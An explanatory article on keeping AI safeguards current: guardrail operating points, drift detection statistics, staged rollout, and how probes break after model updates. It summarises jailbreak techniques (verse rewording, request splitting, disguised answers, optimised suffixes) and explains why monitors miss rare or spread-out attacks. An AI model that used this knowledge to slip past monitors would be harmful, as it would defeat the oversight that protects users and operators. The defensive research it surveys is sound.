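# Adaptive security controls for AI systems: drift monitoring, policy-as-code and staged rollout of mitigations

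## Why safeguards for AI systems have to keep changing

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, come with safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the company that runs it adds filters, permission rules and monitoring. A safeguard that worked well at release may work badly months later, even if nobody has changed it, because developers replace the model, users make new kinds of requests and attackers find new ways past the filters.

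Adaptive security keeps safeguards current through a repeating loop. Operators notice a change, find out which attacks now work, build an updated safeguard, record it as a versioned policy, release it in stages and undo it if it fails. Antivirus makers have long worked this way. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop at Cisco and treats protection for language models like protection against malware, as something that lowers risk but cannot guarantee immunity.

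A *control* is any model safeguard that people can change after deployment: a classifier, a threshold, a rule, a safety instruction or the model's own safety training. A *mitigation* is a change someone makes to a control to stop a specific problem.

### The controls around a deployed model

Suppose a bank runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up their accounts. An access rule limits which accounts the assistant may open. A *guardrail* is a separate classifier that screens a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and blocks or flags some of them. Here it scores the customer's message and perhaps the draft answer. Safety instructions, which the bank places before the customer's text, list topics to decline. The model is also trained to refuse some requests regardless of those instructions. Afterwards, analysts search the logs for patterns of abuse that no single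 message would reveal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a similar set of classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic combines them because each layer alone is an imperfect defence.

Attackers target these layers in two ways. A *jailbreak* is an input written to make a model do what its safeguards forbid. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert the model from its user's request. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the damage depends on what the model can access. An attack that only gets forbidden text from a plain chatbot can make an assistant connected to other systems read, write or send data.

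The bank can change rules, thresholds and safety instructions much faster than some of its other controls, because each change means editing only a line of text or a number. Swanda and colleagues write pattern-matching rules in YARA, a format that malware analysts use, as immediate protection against a newly reported attack. They test each rule on a set of ordinary prompts before release. These rules suit attacks that follow a fixed template, but they miss many rewordings.

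A guardrail classifier generalises better but takes longer, because its owner has to collect or generate examples of the attack, train on them and check what else has changed. A retrained classifier may start to block requests that the old one let through. Swanda and colleagues therefore release classifiers gradually and observe them carefully, which they note conflicts with the pace of ordinary software releases.

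The model is the slowest part of an AI system to change because its developer has to train, test and release a new version. A bank that rents the model has to wait for that release. A new version also changes the model's other behavior.

### Measuring a guardrail

A guardrail classifier gives each request a score and flags every request whose score reaches a *threshold* that the operator chooses. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless requests it flags, and its *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful requests it flags. The two rates at the threshold in use make up the guardrail's *operating point*.

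In a simple example, a guardrail flags any request that scores above a threshold of 55. Five harmless requests score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60, and four harmful ones score 50, 65, 70 and 80, so the guardrail flags one of the harmless requests and three of the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 45 would catch the fourth harmful request without flagging any more harmless ones, but lowering it to 35 would also flag a second harmless request.

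*AUROC* is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, and it doesn't depend on the threshold. The example has 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request. The harmful request scores higher in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.95. In the remaining pair, the harmful request scores 50 and the harmless one 60. Now suppose a change elsewhere in the system adds 20 points to every score while the threshold stays at 55.

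| | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 | 50, 65, 70, 80 | 20% | 75% | 0.95 |
| After | 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 70, 85, 90, 100 | 40% | 100% | 0.95 |

The guardrail now blocks twice as many harmless requests as before, but an operator who tracks only AUROC would not notice. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, which has not changed.

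### How a control goes stale

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs, their correct labels or the model, relative to the conditions a control was built for.

When a bank's supplier replaces its AI model with a new version, a guardrail that reads the model's internal states receives different numbers and can start blocking customers who ask how to report a stolen card. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, saw one guardrail's false-positive rate rise from 1.01% to 15.12% after an update, while its AUROC barely changed. The model's own resistance to attack can also get worse from one release to the next. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Claude models and found the newest the easiest to jailbreak, although he used a different attacker model for that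 test, which may account for part of the gap.

Traffic changes when the bank opens its assistant to customers in Portugal and messages arrive in a language that barely appears in the guardrail's training data. The correct label for a request can also change while its wording stays the same. If the bank decides to let the assistant discuss mortgage rates, a guardrail that still blocks the subject is wrong.

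The third cause is a new attack technique. In 2026 The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reported that researchers in Italy had bypassed the safety controls of 31 AI systems by rewording harmful requests as verse. The attack worked without any change to the controls, because their designers had not prepared them for poetry.

Safeguards can weaken quickly as attackers adapt. In *DARWIN* (2026), an attacker program collects jailbreak strategies while a guardrail trains against them. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage, while later guardrails held up better against earlier attackers. Tests with a fixed list of attacks miss this effect, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against later attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled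 Task Alignment* (2026) reports that some of the defences with the best results on a fixed list let through up to 50% of attacks once the attacker could adapt to them.

### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time from when an attack first works against a system until the mitigation covers all traffic. It has four parts:

exposure window = time to notice + time to build a fix + time to check it + time to roll it out

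A hypothetical assistant handles 10 million requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, and its operator has set the guardrail to flag 1% of the harmless ones. Someone discovers a new attack. People try it 100 times a day and it succeeds half the time, so 50 attacks get through each day until the operator blocks it.

The guardrail in this example already stops about 100,000 harmless requests a day. If the operator responded to the new attack by lowering the threshold until the false-positive rate reached 2%, the guardrail would stop another 100,000. Even if it then caught every attempt, that would be 2,000 more harmless requests stopped for each successful attack prevented. Swanda and colleagues list the rarity of attacks within legitimate traffic among the reasons detection is hard. It is also why operators prefer a mitigation aimed at the particular attack. The example's 1% false-positive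 rate is a round number, and a well-built system can do better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's real traffic, which would be about 5,000 requests a day here.

Monitoring, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and automated red teaming (programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf) shorten the time it takes to notice a new attack. Red teaming can eliminate that delay if the defenders find the attack first. Techniques that turn a handful of observed attacks into a large training set shorten the time it takes to build a defense. *Policy-as-code*, the practice of keeping rules as machine-readable, versioned and tested files that a separate engine enforces, shortens the time it takes to check a defense, because the tests run automatically at every change.

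Careful operators roll out new controls slowly on purpose, even though this leaves the system exposed for longer. They may first run a control in *shadow mode*, logging its decisions on live traffic without acting on them. They may then use a *canary rollout*, applying the control to a small share of traffic and widening that share only if health measures hold. At 10 million requests a day, a faulty mitigation can do more damage in an hour than the attack it targets does in a week. Operators can shorten these stages if they have a dependable *rollback*, the return to an earlier version of a control or model. However, after a rollback the attack works again until a better fix arrives.

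### Strong safeguards or fast repairs

Researchers disagree about where to put most of the effort: into safeguards that hold, or into repairing them quickly when they break.

Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote rules defining harmful and permissible content, generated training examples from them, and trained one classifier to screen the model's inputs and another to screen its outputs. Cunningham and colleagues then attacked this design and found two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The redesigned classifier judges each answer together with its question. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system, nobody found a jailbreak that drew answers to all eight test questions, which concerned weapons of mass destruction,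 in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

The argument for this approach is that no later patch can undo some harms. The barrier does not have to be perfect. Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, says the question is how much effort a jailbreak takes, since enough effort deters a lot of people. The drawback is that safeguards also restrict ordinary users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched its Fable 5 model knowing that the safeguards would block many legitimate biology questions and pass them to a less capable model.

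In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class after seeing a few examples. They note that attackers had publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release, and that a decade of work on the similar problem in image recognition had brought little progress. In their tests, the best method cut the success of attacks more than 240-fold after one example of each strategy, and more than 15-fold for unseen variants. Swanda and colleagues go further and call rapid response "the only practical solution", because it can stop an attack before it reaches a large share of customers.

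Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a fast repair comes too late if a single harmful output can cause great damage. It works best when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to achieve anything. Fifty successful attacks a day that each produce an insult are a nuisance until the patch arrives, but fifty that each produce a usable weapon recipe are a disaster on the first day. Defenders also have to notice an attack before they can respond, and a careful attacker leaves little evidence.

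So the disagreement depends largely on how much harm one successful attack does. The two camps share premises, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* concedes in its introduction that no defence is perfectly robust. They also overlap in membership: Alwin Peng, Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma co-wrote both that paper and *Rapid Response*.

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government put export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that the company objected that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry if it became the general standard. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over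 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Access returned on July 1. The company has since drafted a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, partly to match the speed of a response to the potential harm.

### The state of monitoring

Both approaches need people to see when a safeguard has failed, and practice is weakest here. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. They held three workshops with practitioners in April and May 2025, reviewed 87 papers, and concluded that best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring AI systems after release are "nascent".

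Several of their findings concern how long it takes to notice a problem. Practitioners found drift hard to detect, and they lacked both trusted standards for monitoring tools and agreed baselines for measuring deviations. Correct labels for live traffic often arrive late, cost too much or never arrive, and nobody can compute a true-positive rate without labelled harmful requests. Organisations also share information about attacks poorly, because there is no central place to report incidents and each public database applies its own criteria.

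Finding a problem did not always lead to a fix. One workshop participant said the plan was unclear once monitoring found an anomaly, and others asked who was responsible for fixing it. Meanwhile, suppliers released new versions and features faster than customers could work out how to monitor them.

This evidence shows what practitioners found difficult. Rao and colleagues did not measure how many organisations monitor badly or how much harm followed. They worked from notes of the discussions, and their literature search ended in June 2025, so it does not cover newer tools. Even so, the open questions they list are basic. Participants did not agree on how often to monitor, or on whether to re-evaluate on a schedule or after an event such as a model update. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Until labels become cheaper, an operator who wants to check daily has to watch quantities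 that don't require labels, such as the mix of incoming requests and the spread of the guardrail's scores.

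## Detecting drift in traffic and in guardrail scores

Live traffic rarely comes with correct labels, so operators compare recent traffic with a *reference*, a saved set of requests and scores from a period when the guardrail worked. This comparison is an imperfect substitute for labels, because traffic can change without harming the guardrail's performance, and the guardrail can fail while the traffic looks the same.

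### Three kinds of drift

Let x be a request and y its correct label, harmful or harmless. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of drift according to which probability changes. The paper is about medical AI, but its definitions also apply to guardrails.

*Covariate shift* is a change in p(x), the mix of requests, while p(y | x), the correct label for any given request, stays the same. The bank's launch in Portugal is an example, since a request to empty someone else's account is as harmful in Portuguese as in English.

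*Label shift* is a change in p(y), the share of requests that are harmful, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. Suppose the bank's guardrail catches 75% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Someone then posts a link to the assistant on a forum for jailbreakers, and harmful requests rise from 100 to 10,000 per million. The guardrail's operating point is unchanged, but it now misses 2,500 harmful requests per million instead of 25.

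*Concept drift* is a change in p(y | x), such as the one caused by the bank's decision to allow questions about mortgage rates. The messages and their scores stay the same, so comparing them cannot reveal the change. Because the bank made the decision, it can re-test the guardrail the same day.

New jailbreaks change what harmful requests look like and often how many there are. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, assume that both p(x) and p(y) change while the correct label of a given prompt stays fixed. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The attackers in their data did not know about the detector, so its performance might have declined sooner against people trying to evade it.

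### Why the failure is silent

A guardrail that misses an attack returns an ordinary "harmless" verdict, with no error message to flag the failure. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently in this way when their inputs change. Most operators already track the number of blocked requests, but this does not help much in detecting missed attacks. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harmful requests that get past a guardrail count as passed traffic and do not change the block count.

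A guardrail can stop working completely without raising an error. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden text before answering, to rate the risk of 100 prompts each. With replies limited to 16 tokens (word fragments), all three used every token on hidden reasoning and returned empty strings for every prompt. A system that treats an empty score as "safe" would let everything through. An operator can catch this failure without labels by counting empty scores.

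### Comparing recent scores with a reference

The *population stability index* (PSI) comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the customers behind a credit model. The operator sorts scores into groups and compares each group's share of recent traffic, pⱼ, with its share of the reference, qⱼ:

PSI = Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

A group contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise. Customarily, a total below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023, *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*).

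Suppose the bank's guardrail flagged 10% of messages in the reference period and flags 20% now. With two groups, flagged and unflagged, the index is

(0.20 − 0.10) × ln(0.20 / 0.10) + (0.80 − 0.90) × ln(0.80 / 0.90) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081

The guardrail now stops twice as many messages, and the index is still under the usual alert level.

The customary cut-offs also don't account for the number of scores the operator has. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a better method, in which the operator draws a random sample of the same size from the reference shares, computes its PSI, repeats this many times, and sets the cut-off at the value that only 5% of the simulated samples exceed. For ten equal groups and 100 scores, a standard approximation puts that value at about 0.17, and the customary 0.1 would raise an alarm on roughly a third of samples with no drift. With 10,000 scores the 5% value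 is about 0.0017, so the customary cut-off would miss statistically obvious changes. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) likewise criticises fixed cut-offs for triggering too many rebuilds in small samples and too few in large ones.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance* needs no groups. For every score s, the operator computes the share of recent scores at or below s and the share of reference scores at or below s. The KS distance is the largest gap between the two:

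D = maxₛ | F_recent(s) − F_reference(s) |

In the earlier example, the scores of all nine requests rose by 20 points while the AUROC stayed at 0.95. Seven of the old scores are at or below 65, but only four of the new ones are, so the KS statistic D is 3/9, or 0.33. KS therefore changes with this kind of shift, while AUROC does not.

If two batches of n scores come from the same source, the distance D between them exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) only 5% of the time. For two windows of 100 scores, that cut-off is 0.19. A distance of 0.33 would raise an alarm, but the rise in flagged messages from 10% to 20% is a gap of only 0.10 at the guardrail's threshold. The operator would need about 370 scores in each window to distinguish that gap from chance.

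With very large windows, tests can flag changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%, and the KS test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15%, though no lender would rebuild a model over a shift that small. An operator with heavy traffic therefore needs a measure of the size of a change. The same paper suggests taking the smaller of each group's before and after shares and adding these up, which gives the proportion of traffic that still overlaps. In the bank's case it is 0.10 + 0.80, or 90%.

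To monitor a live stream, Leong keeps a sliding window of the latest 100 or 200 scores and recomputes D against a frozen reference whenever a new score arrives. A frozen reference can raise false alarms as harmless traffic changes, so Leong recommends a rolling one for long deployments. But a rolling reference could absorb a slow drift before anyone saw it, so an operator has to decide whether false alarms or missed drift would be worse.

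### Comparing the requests themselves

A new kind of attack may get the same scores as harmless requests. The requests can still differ in meaning, so some monitors look at *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts. Similar texts tend to get similar lists. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares two batches of embeddings:

MMD² = (average similarity within the recent batch) + (average similarity within the reference batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

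The similarity of embeddings a and b is usually exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant σ. If the average similarity is 0.9 within each batch and 0.2 between them, MMD² is 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.2, or 1.4. If the average between batches is also 0.9, MMD² is zero. To find the alarm threshold, the operator shuffles reference embeddings into random pairs of batches many times and records how large MMD² gets by chance.

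Rabanser and colleagues compared many ways of detecting changed data and got the best results from statistical tests on representations from a pre-trained classifier. In Leong's tests, MMD caught all 120 changed streams at the first full window of 100 requests, with false alarms on 0% to 10% of unchanged windows, depending on the classifier. MMD detects that traffic has changed but does not show whether the guardrail is handling it badly. A popular new product at the bank could trigger it as easily as a new attack.

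### Testing continuously without constant false alarms

Suppose the bank runs a test each morning with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 days, if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Checking after every request raises it further. Sequential tests avoid this problem by adding up evidence over time and using a threshold that accounts for the repeated checks.

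*CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, keeps one running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

Here p₀ is the probability of the latest observation under normal conditions, and p₁ is its probability after the change the operator wants to catch. If the normal flag rate is 10% and the operator wants to catch a rise to 20%, each flagged message adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, and each unflagged one subtracts 0.12. While the rate stays at 10%, the total falls by an average of 0.037 per message, and the floor at zero keeps evidence of normal traffic from accumulating and delaying a later alarm. Once the rate reaches 20%, the total rises by an average of 0.044 per message, and the alarm triggers when the total crosses a threshold h.

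A higher h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. With h = ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, the average wait for a false alarm is at least a million messages, and CUSUM detects the doubled flag rate after roughly 310 messages. Raising h to make that minimum a billion messages increases the delay only to about 470. The delay depends far more on the size of the change. If the rate rises from 10% to 11%, detection takes about 25,600 messages at the lower h and 38,400 at the higher.

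These figures follow a general rule. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), even a method that knows both distributions in advance needs a delay of about log(A) / D(P‖Q), where A is the average wait for a false alarm. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change each observation provides. The formula holds when A is much longer than 1 / D(P‖Q). A change that barely affects each request therefore takes many requests to detect, whatever statistic is used.

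A *betting martingale* treats monitoring as a gamble against the claim that nothing has changed. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each message:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ (Tₜ − μ₀))

Tₜ is 1 for a flagged message and 0 otherwise, μ₀ is the normal rate of 10%, and λₜ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must fix before the message arrives. With λ = 1.11, the stake doubles on each flagged message and loses 11% on each unflagged one. At the normal rate the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89, which is 1, so the gambler has no expected gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, compared with 79% in a month for the repeated daily test.

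But a gambler who keeps making the same bet goes nearly broke during a long quiet period. After 1,000 normal messages, it would take more than 800 messages at the doubled flag rate just to recover the lost stake. Change detectors avoid this by starting a new gambler at every step. According to *E-detectors* (2022), Gary Lorden's older method waits for a single gambler to reach the threshold, whereas an e-detector can combine the gamblers' evidence and raise the alarm sooner. The method in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) adds the stakes together and raises the alarm when the sum reaches A. The average wait for a false alarm is then at least A steps, and the chance of one within the first m steps is at most m/A. With one step a day and A = 1,000, that chance is at most 3% in the first 30 days.

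The bound for the first m steps matters because a long average wait can hide early false alarms. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) explains that a monitor can have a long average wait and still give many of its false alarms near the start, as long as a few very long waits make up for them. The bound rules this out for an e-detector. A separate version of the method caps the chance of ever giving a false alarm by giving gamblers who start later smaller and smaller stakes, which makes it slower to detect a change that comes late.

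All of these guarantees depend on knowing the normal baseline. Leong simulated a betting test with a 5% limit and found false alarms in 0% to 0.8% of streams when the true reference average was known, and in 1.0% to 4.5% when the test estimated that average from 500 scores.

### How the detectors perform on safety classifiers

The largest test of these methods on guardrails is Leong's benchmark of 800 runs. It covers four classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, and five kinds of change: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts rewritten in Singlish (Singapore's English-based creole), harmful text inside long conversations, real jailbreaks from public collections, and harmful prompts with machine-optimised suffixes. In each run, the classifier scored 500 harmless prompts and then 300 changed ones, while a sliding-window KS monitor tracked the scores. Leong set the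 alarm threshold by running the monitor on 50 streams with no change.

A run counted as a success only if the monitor raised its alarm after the change and stayed quiet on a matching unchanged stream. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). With a window of 100, it took an average of 39.7 prompts to detect the change. It eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so all 106 failures were false alarms, raised either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

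The detection delay depended on both the classifier and the type of change. On paraphrased prompts, the monitor needed about 28 prompts with a small classifier based on the DeBERTa language model and 86 with ShieldGemma. But on prompts with optimised suffixes, it needed 37 with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. A threshold or expected delay worked out on one guardrail may therefore be wrong for another.

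Leong acknowledges that the monitor detected an artificial jump in the scores, because the reference prompts were harmless and the changed ones mostly harmful. The benchmark did not measure whether the monitor detects a guardrail losing accuracy. The test program also cut each text to 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 long-conversation examples contained only the harmless wrapping. In those runs the monitor detected unusual text and could not have detected an attack.

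Leong ran a smaller test that comes closer to what operators fear, using 22 suffix attacks that had caused DeBERTa to score harmful prompts as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack gets a low score and the monitor treats low scores as normal. On the same attacks, the monitor on Llama Guard's scores raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs, because the suffixes had not fooled Llama Guard.

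Real traffic also makes false alarms more common. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic brought the rate down to 2.6%, so operators should set thresholds on their own traffic. It is unclear whether CUSUM works better on mixed traffic. In one run it raised a false alarm on every mixed stream, while in another run of the same experiment its false-alarm rate barely changed. Leong did not resolve the difference.

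CUSUM is mainly useful for detecting weak, steady contamination. In a simulation, the KS monitor caught at least 80% of cases only once 20% of requests were of the new kind. CUSUM reached that rate at 4%, after about 930 requests. Leong found that the betting test was no faster than KS, taking 35.7 prompts on average with the same reference scores, compared with 27.5 for KS.

Leong also tried to have the guardrail adjust itself after an alarm, using *conformal prediction*. This method gives each request a set of possible labels that includes the correct one 90% of the time on traffic like the calibration data. If the set contains both labels or neither, the guardrail abstains and could pass the request to a person. After an alarm, the system gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic.

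Reweighting worked for only one of the four classifiers. On paraphrased prompts, the share of label sets containing the correct label fell from 91% to about 40% for DeBERTa, and reweighting raised it to about 79%. For Llama Guard, the share fell from 89% to about 18%, and reweighting added only 1.5 points. The method estimates its weights by training a small model to tell old requests from new ones. With thousands of numbers in each embedding and only a few hundred examples, that model separated the two groups perfectly and gave every old example the same minimum weight, so reweighting had little effect. Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised Llama Guard's share from 55.5% to 88.5% on real jailbreaks, but Leong did not measure whether it helped with the other kinds of change. Until someone does, an alarm justifies collecting labels but not automatic repair.

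Sandoval and Topcu monitor something closer to accuracy, the estimated chance that each guardrail verdict is wrong. They estimate it with small classifiers trained on the guardrail's internal states, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" ones. A CUSUM-style test on each classifier's estimates then detects whether the guardrail has begun to miss harm or block too much. They tested this on Llama Guard 3 by starting with clean traffic and slowly mixing in a new category of content until it made up 30%. The monitor caught all ten categories in all ten repetitions. At the first alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5% of requests, compared with 13.4% for a KS test on scores. About 420 items of the new category had arrived by the time it reached 11.5%. The monitor also raised 14 false alarms on 90 clean streams, while the KS test raised none.

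### A rare attack in heavy traffic

A tenth of all requests is a very large share for one attack. The hypothetical assistant with 10 million requests a day received 100 attempts at a new attack, or one in every 100,000 requests. Even if all 100 had scores that no harmless request gets, they would increase the KS distance by only 0.00001. With a full day of traffic in each window, the cut-off for significance at the 5% level is 0.0006, sixty times that increase.

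Flag counts are no better for detecting the change. The guardrail flags about 100,000 harmless requests a day, and chance alone moves that number by about 315 either way, so the 50 attempts it stops are too few to stand out. Even a CUSUM tuned to this change, with a threshold low enough to give a false alarm every 100 days on average, would take about six weeks to detect it.

Monitoring smaller segments of traffic makes an attack easier to detect because there is less normal traffic to hide it. Dolin and colleagues warn that an average can hide a decline in a particular group of patients, and the same is true of groups of users. Suppose all 100 attempts come through a partner's app that normally sends 2,000 messages a day, of which the guardrail usually flags about 20, give or take 4 or 5. The 50 attempts it stops would raise the count to about 70, far too many to attribute to chance. Testing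 500 such segments daily at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms a day, so each segment needs a stricter test. With a 1-in-10,000 daily chance of a false alarm per segment, the operator would get one about every 20 days and would still catch the jump to 70. This check would miss an attacker who spreads the attempts across many segments or whose prompts the guardrail never flags.

A second guardrail can also expose an attack aimed at the first, because the two score the attacked prompt differently. Leong found that 37 of 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe had a larger gap between DeBERTa's and Llama Guard's scores than 95% of ordinary prompts did. But at 10 million requests a day, that threshold would also flag about 500,000 harmless requests, far more than people could read.

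Labelled samples are the only direct way to measure accuracy, and they work much better for common errors than for rare attacks. If the guardrail's false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 5% and the bank labels 300 harmless messages, it should find about 15 wrongly flagged instead of 3. But 1,000 random messages have only about a 1% chance of including any of the day's 100 attempts. Labels become more useful once an alarm has shown where to look. Sandoval and Topcu labelled batches of 300 items after each alarm and used them to retrain their error estimators. In 79 of 100 cases this restored the earlier standard within the labelling budget. When they tested the same system on a series of new categories, two later ones set off no alarm because earlier attacks had become part of the baseline for normal traffic. The system therefore collected no labels for those two, so nobody could tell whether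 they had done harm.

Unlike random sampling, user reports identify specific conversations that someone already believes went wrong. A customer has reason to complain if the guardrail blocks their report of a stolen card or if their assistant follows instructions hidden in an email, but someone who jailbreaks the assistant for their own purposes has no reason to report it.

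## When the model changes under a fixed guardrail

The monitors described so far need live traffic to raise an alarm. But a model update usually has a release date, so an operator can test the guardrail on the new model before any customer uses it. This test matters most for guardrails that read the model's internal states, because an update can break them even if requests stay the same.

### How a probe depends on its model

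For each token of a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, at every layer. A *probe* is a small classifier that developers train on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind takes the hidden states x₁ to xₙ of a request's n tokens at one layer, multiplies each by a fixed list of weights w, and averages the results:

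score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

The guardrail compares this score with its threshold, T. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the hidden states. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as classifiers built from full language models with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and Google now uses probes in Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe works well alongside a separate classifier because their errors are more independent than those of two separate classifiers.

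But the probe's weights only suit the model they were fitted to. Suppose a model had two numbers in each hidden state, the probe's weights were 2 and −1, and the threshold was 2. A customer's question about a stolen card produces averages of 1.0 and 0.5, so it scores 1.5 and passes. After an update, the same question produces 1.4 and 0.1, so it scores 2.7 and the guardrail blocks it.

Guardrails that read only text, such as Llama Guard, don't depend on hidden states in this way. Duan (2026) notes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that operators can reuse these guardrails more easily across models, but lose the information inside the model. Guardrails that screen answers still need testing after an update, because the new model may phrase its answers differently.

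### Eighteen tests of a frozen threshold

The rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier was the largest that Shire and Kim found. They tested 16 pairs of public models, each an older and a newer version of the same size, and repeated the test for two pairs on a second dataset, making 18 cases. In each case they trained a probe on the older model using 4,000 labelled prompts and set the threshold to flag at most 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then switched to the newer model without changing the probe or threshold. They counted a case as a failure if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell to half or less.

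In the first phase, the rate at least doubled in 8 of 9 cases. In the second phase, 3 of 9 cases failed, two by over-blocking and one by under-blocking. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases.

The under-blocking case was an update of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model from version 0.1 to 0.2. The probe's false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC hardly changed, falling from 0.978 to 0.973. A bank in this position would receive fewer complaints about blocked messages but miss more than twice as many harmful requests.

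The 8-of-9 result probably overstates the risk of an ordinary update. Most first-phase cases replaced a raw "base" model with the chat model its developer had trained from it, a change a bank would rarely make. Shire and Kim also fed both models plain text without the chat format. Four second-phase cases are closer to an ordinary update because each replaced a released chat model with its successor. In one, the guardrail blocked too much; in another, it blocked too little; and in the other two, its false-positive rate stayed close to the target. Four cases are too few to estimate how often updates cause problems, and none of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

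A steady false-positive rate on ordinary prompts can hide a rise in false positives on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts rose by only 17%. But the probe flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from the harmless part of XSTest, which consists of safe questions that sound dangerous. A bank customer who asks how to kill a standing order could be wrongly flagged in the same way.

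### Why the ranking survives and the threshold fails

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with a *two-moment model*, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and are μ₁ and σ₁ after it, the model moves each old score s to

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

The share of moved scores at or above T is the model's figure for the new false-positive rate.

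Suppose a guardrail's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of these requests. If a model update adds 1 to every score, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the guardrail flags 9.2% of harmless requests.

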